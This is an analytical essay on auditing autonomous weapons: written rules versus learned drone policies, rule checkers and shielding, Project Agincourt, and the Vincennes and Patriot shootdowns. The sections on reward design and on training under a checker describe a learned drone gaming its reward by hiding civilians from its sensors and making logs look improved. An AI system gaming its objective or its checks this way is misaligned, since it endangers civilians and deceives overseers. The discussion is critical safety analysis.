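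Designers could use better recognition to reduce mistakes. Wood assumes that designers acting in good faith will choose conservative settings, which miss more real targets but make fewer wrong strikes. He bases this on the rule in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The assumption matters a great deal because a force that is losing helicopters will be tempted to use better recognition to strike more often.

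Readable rules can also save lives, though more slowly. If corrections like the one at the port reduced the rule-bound drone's wrong strikes from 40 to 20, it would make fewer than an adaptive drone that stayed at 25. Engineers can also retrain the adaptive drone, though with less certainty about side effects. The moral argument therefore depends on how the weapons compare over a whole campaign, including the time each takes to correct, which a single test cannot measure.

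### Who needs the explanation

Explainable AI is a family of methods for explaining why an opaque system produced a particular output. The Pentagon and the Red Cross both consider explainability important for responsible use. Wood agrees that it helps engineers design weapons and investigate faults, but doubts that it helps the people who send them into battle very much.

If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during flight. Explanations prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, lighting condition and temperature at which it might encounter a target, and a representative list would be too long to use.

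Explanations can mislead a human supervisor. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software marks the parts of a picture of a dog that supported two different answers. The marks for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. An officer who saw only the marks for "Siberian husky" might think the system had good reasons for its answer. Fuller explanations take longer to read, and officers in combat don't have the time. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and train people less thoroughly on the specific system they use.

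Wood would rather adaptive weapons had handlers, as combat dogs do. A dog's decision-making is opaque, but someone who has trained with it can usually tell when it will behave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger. An animal psychologist might understand dogs better in general but still predict this dog's behavior less accurately than Wood can.

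The argument is persuasive about explanations during a mission, but much of the case for auditability concerns the time before and after one. The reviewer at the port was troubleshooting, and Wood says explanations are valuable for that work. His warning about misleading explanations also applies less to written rules, because a written condition is itself part of what produced the decision. The marks on the dog's picture come from a method that tries to explain what a network did, and that method can be wrong.

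The comparison with dogs is in one respect better than it looks, because copies of a frozen policy share the same parameters. A handler who has flown fifty of them in exercises has learned something about the fifty-first, even if each is destroyed on its first real mission. A dog handler cannot transfer experience so directly. But the copies also share their faults, and if technicians retrain the policy every 48 hours, as West and colleagues would like, the handler's experience is with a version no longer in use. An army will find it hard to have both familiar systems and very fast updates.

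### Responsibility before launch

An officer who launches an adaptive drone cannot read its reasons and cannot stop it once the link is down. Some critics conclude that no human being has meaningful control over it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, replies that control can come entirely from decisions taken before launch. His argument has four main premises:

1. Machines do not decide or act in the moral sense. They run processes that people set going.
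2. People can control a weapon without supervising it in flight, as they already do with anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that guide themselves after launch.
3. People can rule out many unwanted outcomes in advance through their choice of hardware, place, time and targeting settings.
4. Someone who understands a weapon well enough to foresee what it may do, and limits it accordingly, is using it to extend their own will.

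If all four are true, the person who launched the weapon remains responsible for the results, including the bad ones.

The third premise is the most practical. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this could keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. The commander could also require a camera to confirm the other sensors' readings, or load a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never attack. Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set such rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not always in the firing loop. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues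 that limits on a system's autonomy make human control of it possible.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands direct control over each attack. As Wood points out, that demand would also rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. But his idea of control is modest. He says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls it, though negligently. An inquiry that finds an officer controlled a weapon therefore knows whom to question, but not whether the launch was acceptable. Wood accepts this, and says that his argument is not necessarily in favour of such weapons.

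The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which requires the same foresight as Devitt's account of moral responsibility. A commander can know in advance that a weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers, but may not know that a learned recognition system fails on a truck carrying a ladder. Tight limits still help, because an unknown weakness involving trucks does no harm where there are no trucks. The argument is therefore strongest in empty places and for short periods, and weakens as the area fills with things on which nobody has tested the weapon.

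Most of the limits in these examples are also written rules, such as a box on a map, a time of day or a list of markings. The examples therefore support learned behaviour inside fixed limits better than a weapon whose behaviour is entirely learned. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, because he assumes that people have ultimate control over the program.

He is more worried about software that recommends targets to people. Officers who come to trust it more than themselves may approve whatever it suggests, which he calls offloading the will to a machine. If he is right, requiring human approval for every strike does not guarantee human judgement. Judgement can also be missing before launch, since an officer may make every decision the argument requires by copying yesterday's box and settings onto today's mission without thinking about them.

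### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, an institution built around judging autonomous systems by results. A four-star officer will lead the command, and a team called Project Agincourt will set it up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, explains that Hegseth named the team after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army.

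The project's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. In a letter of 19 October, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, they wrote, "Evidence will decide outcomes." The Pentagon is to use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems it buys in large numbers and which it drops. They added that a system would count as ready only if commanders could use it in combat.

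This argument, like the moral one, puts results first, but it does not favour learned weapons over rule-bound ones. A drone with four written conditions could win the competitions. The letter's goal of "a system built to adapt at scale" refers to how soldiers and manufacturers develop equipment together. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that Hegseth also explicitly called for faster learning and adaptation in his founding memorandum. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2026), similarly promises a "continuous learning engine" in its call for proposals for a drone-swarm project, meaning quarterly events where operators and engineers work on hardware and software.

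According to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, the project measures success by how quickly scalable solutions reach problems in the field. A weapon could do well on that measure and still hit the wrong vehicle too often. Assessing the moral argument therefore requires counting wrong strikes as well as successes.

The command does not exist yet. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November confirmed the aim of reaching initial capability by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, the project was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress about special powers by the end of the month, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027.

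The president can create such a command without Congress, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers and its own authority to run operational tests. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in the annual defense bill was uncertain. According to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), the start-up money depends on a separate budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

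According to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), the Pentagon says the office that runs the project delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems during the year to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. These figures show how fast the office can deliver, but not how often the drones hit the right target.

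### When the reward misses the purpose

A learned system can score well in a way that its designers did not intend. Suppose a drone's reward deducts points for every civilian its sensors detect near a strike. In training, low approaches from behind a wall may score well because the sensors detect nobody from there. These approaches avoid the penalty without making civilians any safer.

Supporters reply that testing can reveal this. Testers know where every simulated civilian is, including those the drone's sensors miss, so they can compare each mission's score with the harm it caused. If high-scoring missions also harm civilians, the engineers know the reward is wrong. They can rewrite it, retrain the policy and repeat the tests.

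Rule-bound weapons have a version of the same problem. At the port, "has crossed the harbour line" was a poor substitute for "is surveying the port". A reader who knows the purpose may notice such a gap in a written rule before anyone launches the weapon. A reader may also suspect a gap from reading a trained policy's reward, but someone has to watch the policy's behaviour to confirm it.

The reply works only for harms that somebody thought to measure, in situations that somebody thought to include. If no simulated farmer lies down in a ditch when he hears an engine, neither training nor testing in that simulator will show how the drone responds to one who does. This is a problem for supporters, because their case began with the claim that designers cannot foresee everything. They can fairly answer that testers have an easier job than rule-writers, because people can often recognise a bad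 result even if they could not have written a rule to prevent it. Independent testers can also add their own scenarios and fly the drone over real ground.

All of this takes time and money, and each retrained version needs at least some of it again. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of civilian harm.

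## The case for a learned system under a fixed rule checker

Some engineers would build the whole weapon around a learned system that chooses actions and a checker that permits or blocks them under written rules. They hope to keep the skill that comes from training and still give reviewers a set of rules short enough to read.

### From proposal to action

Suppose the launcher-hunting drone has a trained policy, and a rule checker running on its own computer. Each decision goes through these steps:

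1. The policy proposes an action, such as "descend and circle" or "strike this vehicle".
2. The checker tests the action against geographic limits. The flight path and any point of impact have to lie inside the box.
3. The checker tests for human authorisation. Here the commander has approved strikes on one type of launcher until 06:00.
4. The checker tests the other rules of engagement, such as the score of at least 0.90 and the 150 metres clear of civilians.
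5. If the action passes every test, the drone carries it out. If it fails one, the drone switches to a fallback, such as climbing away and resuming the search, or refers the case to a person.

Referral needs a radio link and time for an answer. After 05:20 the drone has no link, so it has to use the fallback.

In the notation used earlier, the policy produces a proposal p, and the drone carries out the action a:

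p = f(x, s; θ)

a = p if C(p, x, s) = 1, otherwise a = b(x, s)

The checker C returns 1 for "permitted", and b is the fallback. People write both, and training changes only the network's parameters θ, so a reviewer can read C and b without understanding the network.

The first score over the barn is still 0.84. The policy proposes flying lower to see under the netting, and the checker permits it because no rule forbids flying low inside the box. The score then rises to 0.93, the policy proposes a strike, and the checker permits that too. The rule-bound drone missed this launcher because it had no rule for a second look. A closer view of the grain truck might lower the score and block the strike, but neither the policy nor the checker would catch a recognition error they shared.

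### What the design guarantees

A fixed checker guarantees that no action it rejects will reach the controls, as long as nothing can bypass or alter the checker. This holds whatever the policy has learned, even if the policy keeps learning during the mission.

Commanders want a stronger guarantee, that the drone will not break its rules of engagement. This depends on three further conditions. First, the checker needs a correct picture of the situation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasizes this problem in wars where fighters may not wear uniforms and even people struggle to tell them from civilians. Second, the written rules have to capture what their authors meant. Third, a safe fallback has to be available at every moment, which is difficult to ensure.

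Suppose the fallback is to fly home. The drone is 60 kilometres from base, flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has fuel for 40 minutes. Getting home takes 36 minutes, so it can fly directly away from base for only two more minutes. A checker that checked only the box and the clock would permit a longer search leg and leave the drone without enough fuel to return. The checker has to test whether the drone could still get home after the proposed action.

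Once the drone releases a weapon that nobody can divert, there is no fallback. If the weapon takes 20 seconds to arrive, a car moving at 15 metres a second can travel 300 metres before impact. To keep civilians 150 metres from the impact, the checker would have to look for such cars up to 450 metres away. This caution will also block strikes when the car would have turned away.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) lists what engineers must verify about the software itself. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite the faults its designers planned for.

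A fixed rule checker does not guarantee that a mission succeeds. A checker that rejected every strike would keep the drone within its rules, but the drone would never destroy the launcher.

### From airliners to shielding

The idea is older than its use with machine learning. Sha explains it with two programs for sorting a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The computer can still use the fast program if a small verified component prevents it from adding, removing or changing items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

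The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller for a physical machine with a simple, trusted one. The complex controller runs the machine as long as its commands would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller could keep it stable. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. This check doesn't require determining whether a command is the best one, which a controller often can't do.

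Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within limits that the secondary one can handle. This is good evidence that the principle works outside a laboratory. But neither controller learned its behaviour from trial and error, and engineers can define aircraft stability much more exactly than anyone can define excessive civilian harm.

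*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relaxes the earlier requirement that engineers verify the backup controller in advance. It keeps the switch between controllers but uses checks during operation instead. That could help with a drone, since nobody can prove before launch that flying home through defended airspace will be safe.

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech applied a similar structure to weapons in 2009. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their "ethical governor" as a separate module that blocks a proposed attack if it breaks any prohibition or if no rule requires it. If the attack passes, the governor searches for a combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release position that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

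Arkin's team demonstrated it on a simulated aircraft. In one scene, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside an approved attack zone. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because cemeteries counted as protected cultural sites. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the strike after finding a release position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. This decision was based on a table in which the researchers had set the acceptable civilian harm for each of five levels of military importance.

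These scenes show that the logic could run and change a proposed attack. They provide little evidence about a learned weapon in combat, because the control software was set to attack every enemy it identified, the weapons data were invented, and the researchers assumed that accurate identification would become possible. Hyman, a science writer, reports that Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the design. Researchers later adapted the design for healthcare, to monitor interactions between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers.

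The version built for machine learning is called shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a "shield" placed either before or after a system that learns by trial and error. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after it replaces only unsafe actions. Both are meant to restrict the learner only as much as safety requires.

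Their method handles the fallback problem by planning ahead. If a car is heading for a cliff, a rule against driving over the edge is useless unless something makes the car brake well before it gets there. The software treats the problem as a game against the surroundings:

1. It marks every state that breaks a rule.
2. It marks every state from which the surroundings could force the system into a marked one, whatever the system did.
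3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to mark.

W is the set of unmarked states. The shield permits an action only if every next state possible under the model is in W. Each state in W has at least one such action, so a system that starts in W stays there.

The proof holds however the learner works, provided the model of the surroundings allows for everything that could really happen. The model can otherwise be rough. The proof can fail if a driver swerves in a way the model excludes, but if the model assumes that every driver might swerve, the checker will block many harmless actions.

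Shielding is still mainly a research method. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers face several barriers to adding shields to existing learning software, and only one available tool, Tempest, can build them for environments that involve chance. The paper extends Tempest to games with several players, which are closer to combat, and connects it to a standard programming interface for training. This makes experiments easier, but shields for small simulated worlds are still far from what a battlefield would require.

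### The proposals of 2026

*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the manufacturer BAE Systems, describes a similar layered design for a team of drones looking for mobile air defences. Fast reflexes prevent collisions, tactical software moves the drones to get a better view, and a planner keeps revising the mission. A deterministic governance layer then checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geographic limits. In the company's example, the drones find a target and choose a weapon, then stop because a person must make the next decision.

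This is a manufacturer's claim about its own approach, and the article gives no test results. It does not explain what the drones would do if the target were about to leave and nobody answered.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, give far more detail in their proposal for an Autonomy Under Law Architecture. A military planner would write an ordinary operation order and pair paragraphs with coded clauses, each stating a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom the system must notify. A component called a legal interlock would test every action against those clauses and return one of four verdicts:

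- *Allow* lets the action proceed.
- *Deny* blocks it.
- *Escalate* refers it to a responsible person.
- *Forward* passes it to a designated control system.

The clauses needed in flight would run on a dedicated chip inside the drone, so they would still apply without a radio link. Permission to carry out the mission would expire if the drone left a preset area or a preset time ran out. For some classes of attack, the design could require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer.

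It also gives machine learning a limited role inside the checker. A learned component could use an officer's decisions on earlier referrals to deny similar actions or ask for further approval. It could never turn a "deny" into an "allow", so if it learned the wrong lesson, it might block too much or fail to add a useful restriction, but it could not authorise anything the clauses forbid.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and leave fuller discussion of weapons to a later paper. They describe important parts of the architecture as design claims, and no results are yet available from simulations comparing it with existing controls. They also cite a company's provisional patent application for the on-board enforcement, so the proposal has a commercial side.

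The closest tested system they discuss is a set of fixed rules around chatbots that advise public servants. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia scored about 12,600 responses and found that the rules improved all four models they tested. In an earlier study of ten models, a simpler version narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points. This is useful evidence that an outside layer of rules can make very different models behave more alike. But the chatbots answered only single questions, and the researchers' recommendations exclude systems that act on their own.

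Annett and Giordano have changed their synthesized command model, SYNTHComm. Their 2025 version required human approval before an attack, automatic error detection and a way to end the mission early. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense, they call the usual demand for human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the system has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person has few options left.

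They would instead build the commander's priorities into the software from the start. They picture behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies represent slow-changing things, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions. A weighting function, W(f), then strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission and its risks, as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble.

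This addresses a weakness in a checker that acts only when the weapon is about to fire. But weighting only reduces the chance of a strike near a hospital, so the design would also need an outright prohibition. The essay also mentions structured constraints, but it does not explain how they would override the weights, and it reports no test.

### A thousand proposed strikes

Suppose a learned drone flies 1,000 missions and proposes one strike on each. The rules, as intended, allow 910 of the strikes and forbid 90. A mission succeeds if the drone carries out an allowed strike. The checker blocks 100 proposals, 70 of them rightly and 30 wrongly, and lets 20 forbidden strikes through. These figures are invented. The last column shows what might happen if the designers made the checker stricter.

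| | No checker | Checker | Stricter checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals blocked | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Rightly blocked | 0 | 70 | 85 |
| Wrongly blocked | 0 | 30 | 115 |
| Strikes carried out | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| Violations | 90 | 20 | 5 |
| Violation rate | 9.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Mission success rate | 91.0% | 88.0% | 79.5% |

The first checker seems to be a good trade-off. It prevents 70 violations and reduces the number of successful missions by 30. The stricter one prevents only 15 more violations and reduces successful missions by a further 85. If a rule-bound drone succeeded on 80 per cent of the same missions, the learned system would have lost its advantage in mission success.

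A good fallback can recover some of the loss. Suppose the drone with the first checker takes a second look after each block, and this clears 20 of the 30 strikes it had wrongly stopped. Mission success rises to 90 per cent. But the second look might also clear 5 of the 70 forbidden strikes, which makes 25 violations in 925 strikes, or 2.7 per cent. Designers would have to limit how many looks the drone takes, because each one gives a forbidden strike another chance to pass.

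Reviewers would also find the wrong blocks much more easily than the missed violations. The log lists all 100 blocked proposals and the rule that stopped each one, so reviewers can look there for the 30 wrong blocks. The 20 violations that got through are among 900 entries marked "permitted", and to find them someone has to establish what the drone hit.

### Permission without a reason

Critics object that the checker can show that a strike was permitted, but not why the learned system chose it. At the port, the six conditions explained why the battery fired, whereas under a learned policy similar conditions explain only why the drone was allowed to fire. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that a system of this type can report which constraint stopped an action, but that helps least with strikes that were carried out, which an inquiry is most likely to examine.

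Supporters can reply that it is often enough to know that a strike is permitted. If a strike is authorised, inside the permitted area and aimed at a correctly identified target far from civilians, a commander may not need to know which pixels led the learned system to propose it. This is fair for rules that apply to one target at a time, but the law sometimes requires a comparison. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value must pick the one expected to endanger civilians least. A simple checker that tests each strike on its own could let a drone hit a launcher beside a farm when a similar launcher stood in an empty field.

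Designers could add the comparison to the checker, as Arkin's team did with release positions. The checker would then need a list of the alternatives and a way to rank them, so it would start to become a second planner. Each such addition makes the checker more useful but harder for a reviewer to read in full.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) raises the related problem that ethical governors judge single actions or short plans, while harm can build up over a long course of behaviour. Ten strikes might each damage a village's water supply a little and together cut it off. The paper proposes a running measure of how far behaviour has departed from what is acceptable. Shielding already deals with part of this problem, because its rules can cover sequences of events. A checker could add up the damage to the water supply and block any strike that would take the total over a limit, but only if someone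 had included the water supply in its rules.

### When the checker is too strict

The other main objection is that a strict checker removes the advantage of learning. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) calls Arkin's governor a bottleneck that could block many legitimate attacks and eventually make the weapon useless to an army. It also points out that the governor only restricts attacks that other software has proposed. The checker therefore cannot supply a good attack if the policy keeps proposing bad ones.

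Strict rules need not make a learned system worse. A well-designed shield intervenes only when the policy would break a rule, and designers can train the policy with the shield in place so that it learns permitted ways of completing the mission. Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielding improved learning in most of their experiments, but they did not measure how many useful strikes a particular set of military rules would block.

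Training with the checker may teach the policy to produce more forbidden strikes that pass by mistake, because it earns points for every strike that passes. For example, the low approaches that hide civilians from the drone's sensors would also satisfy the 150-metre rule. Blycha and colleagues cite a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system given an incomplete objective will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme. The 20 violations in the example could then become 40 while the number of blocked proposals fell, so the drone's behaviour would appear from the log to have improved.

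## Whether fixed rules make a weapon auditable

Rule-bound weapons and learned weapons under a rule checker both depend on people being able to read the rules and know what the weapon will do. This was possible for the battery at the port, where an engineer could list every combination of answers and find the bad one. But real weapons can have many more rules. Some get their inputs from a camera and a neural network, some of their orders depend on how words like "hostile" are interpreted, and the people who run them make mistakes.

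### Too many combinations to read

Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A reviewer who spent a minute on each combination, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need just over two days for the ten-condition set. The twenty-condition set would take nearly nine years, even if every condition were written as a plain sentence.

The danger comes from rules that are sensible one by one and combine badly. Suppose engineers give a battery these three:

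- IF a friendly track sends no code for 30 seconds, THEN relabel it "unknown".
- IF an unknown track descends steeply towards the battery, THEN relabel it "missile".
- IF a track is labelled "missile", THEN treat it as hostile.

A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder can satisfy all three as it comes in to land at the airfield behind the battery. The battery would then fire on it, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to fire at landing friendly aircraft.

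In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) explains that Aegis operators should update the if-then statements in their ship's doctrine whenever the ship moves to a region with different threats. She found that operators did not trust Aegis to fire without a person's approval, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact and partly because radar makes mistakes near coasts. Her footnote names only one interviewee, a former air-defence instructor, so this is weak evidence about a whole fleet. Still, if the people who enter the rules are unsure of their combined effect, that weakens the argument for readable rules.

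The best reply is formal verification, which means using software to prove that a set of rules can never produce a particular result. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers translate the rules into a logical formula, R.
2. They write a property P that must always hold, such as "the battery never fires automatically at a track it identified as friendly in the past ten minutes".
3. A program called a solver looks for any combination of answers that makes R ∧ ¬P true, meaning that it obeys the rules but breaks the property.
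4. If the solver finds one, engineers have an example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the proof covers every combination.

If the rules forbid firing outside the zone, the solver can eliminate the half-million combinations with a track outside it in one step, instead of checking each one. Solvers can often handle thousands of conditions, although some sets of rules are too hard for every known method. Engineers can also use a solver to find every case in which two versions of the rules behave differently, which is much better than rereading both.

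A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. If none of them concerns aircraft coming in to land, the solver gives no warning about those aircraft. The proof also applies to a model of the weapon, which has to include timers, earlier tracks and anything that other batteries send. Within these limits, supporters of fixed rules have a good answer to the objection about size, provided that they rely on proofs as well as reading. But the label "friendly" or "missile" is an input to the solver, which cannot check whether it is correct.

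### Right rule, wrong object

Suppose the rule-bound drone passes 50 protected objects, such as ambulances and grain trucks, in places where its rules would allow it to strike a launcher. Its recognition software mistakes 4 per cent of such objects for launchers, with scores above 0.90. On average,

50 × 0.04 = 2

of them will pass every rule. The drone will follow its rules correctly and hit both. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one protected object passes is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

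The drone's rules are readable, but as in many modern rule-bound weapons, they rely on an opaque trained network for the decisive fact. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that such software can also become less accurate as a war goes on, for example when soldiers change uniforms. They give no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

Designers could require a second sensor to agree with the camera. If a heat sensor also wrongly accepts 4 per cent of protected objects, and its errors are independent of the camera's, the expected number of wrongly accepted objects falls from two to 50 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.08. Independence is hard to achieve, because a truck with a hot engine and a ladder on its roof may fool both sensors. If the sensors always fail on the same vehicles, the expected number stays at two.

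Supporters of fixed rules can fairly reply that the rules help investigators work out where to look. If an audit like the one at the port finds no fault in the rules, a reviewer can turn to the stored picture and its score. A drone that uses a single learned function to go from images to weapon release may have no separate recognition step to examine.

This narrows the search, but the search may show only that the network was wrong. For some networks, engineers can use verification to prove that no small change in brightness would alter the answer for a particular picture, but they cannot prove that the answer is right, because nobody has defined "launcher" in terms of pixels.

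### Hostile intent as a checklist

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with about 290 people on board. The Navy's investigator, Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, recorded the captain's reasons for believing that the aircraft was hostile. Several would be easy to program: the aircraft did not answer radio warnings, was heading straight for the ship, was gaining speed, and was a few miles off the centre line of its airway.

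All four were true, and all four fit an airliner on a normal flight whose crew did not respond. Evidence from the previous month would not have helped a programmer much in writing the rules. American ships in the region had challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. A programmer could reasonably have concluded that any aircraft a ship challenged was almost certainly military. Conditions meant to protect airliners would also have been unreliable, because air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters and Iranian warplanes sometimes flew along them.

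A reviewer could read such a checklist in a minute and confirm afterwards that the weapon had followed it, but this would not establish that the aircraft had shown hostile intent, which the rules of engagement required. Similarly, a reviewer could check exactly whether a weapon had followed a table of permitted civilian deaths for each kind of target, but the legal test for proportionality is whether the harm is excessive compared with the military advantage expected from the particular attack. Cancelling the helicopter flight would reduce that advantage without changing the table.

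Ray Ramos, who commanded a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks more data will not close this gap. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. Ramos argues that software compares inputs with patterns and does not judge, so people should keep the decision to kill.

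Ramos's own experience is more complicated. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

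A rule requiring three sources to agree would have permitted the same shots, so the episode is a strong warning against relying on agreement between sources. It is weaker evidence that judgement would have done better, because an experienced officer judged the situation and was wrong. Ramos accepts that software that compared the feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His judgement mattered afterwards, when he immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. An officer can also distrust reports that fit together too neatly and ask for another look, but a checklist includes that step only if someone has written it in.

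Supporters of fixed rules can sensibly answer that the commander, rather than the weapon, should settle questions of intent before launch by choosing narrow conditions, such as launchers in an area that civilians have left. This limits where a rule-bound weapon is useful. Ramos would probably accept some of the remaining places, since he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. But some of the best-documented accidents with rule-based American systems happened in air defence.

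### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Aegis system on Vincennes worked as designed. Its radar picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles and recorded a steady climb. The only identification code the system linked to the aircraft was Mode III 6760, and both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

Accounts disagree about whether Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that it "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected the answer. The Navy's report contradicts them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The system held accurate data that fitted an airliner, but people assigned the identity, beginning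 with "unknown, assumed enemy".

An operator made the first serious mistake. He saw a military code, Mode II 1100, on a separate console and announced an F-14 fighter. The console accepted replies only from a distance he had to set by hand, and he had left it set to the airfield while the airliner flew on. The code may therefore have come from another aircraft, on the ground there. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* treats this as established, but the senior officers who reviewed the investigation in 1988 called it possible or plausible.

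Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

After the engagement, the ship sent headquarters a description of the aircraft. The data tapes recorded something quite different:

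| | Ship's message | Data tapes near missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Course | 185° | 211° |
| Codes | Mode II 1100; Mode III 6675 | Mode III 6760 only |

The tapes let investigators establish what the sensors had detected, second by second. Without that record, they might have had little reason to doubt several witnesses who agreed with one another. Investigators could not establish why people remembered a descent, though a medical team suggested stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack perceives evidence that fits it. They also could not recover data from the display system, so they never learned what the captain and his two senior watch officers had done at their consoles.

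Two reviewers read the same evidence but disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. That is a good reason to trust the recorded altitude over a shouted one, but not to let the system fire automatically. A rule to engage any unidentified aircraft that flies straight at the ship and ignores warnings would have applied to Flight 655 even with the correct altitude.

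### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The fault was in a rule. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

Patriot's software labelled a track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, if its flight met certain criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery also received no code from the aircraft identifying it as friendly.

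The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. According to the board, if they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed.

The board could identify what had produced the wrong label and recommend a correction, because the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. It could only infer why there was no friendly code, and it thought a power failure on the aircraft was the most likely reason.

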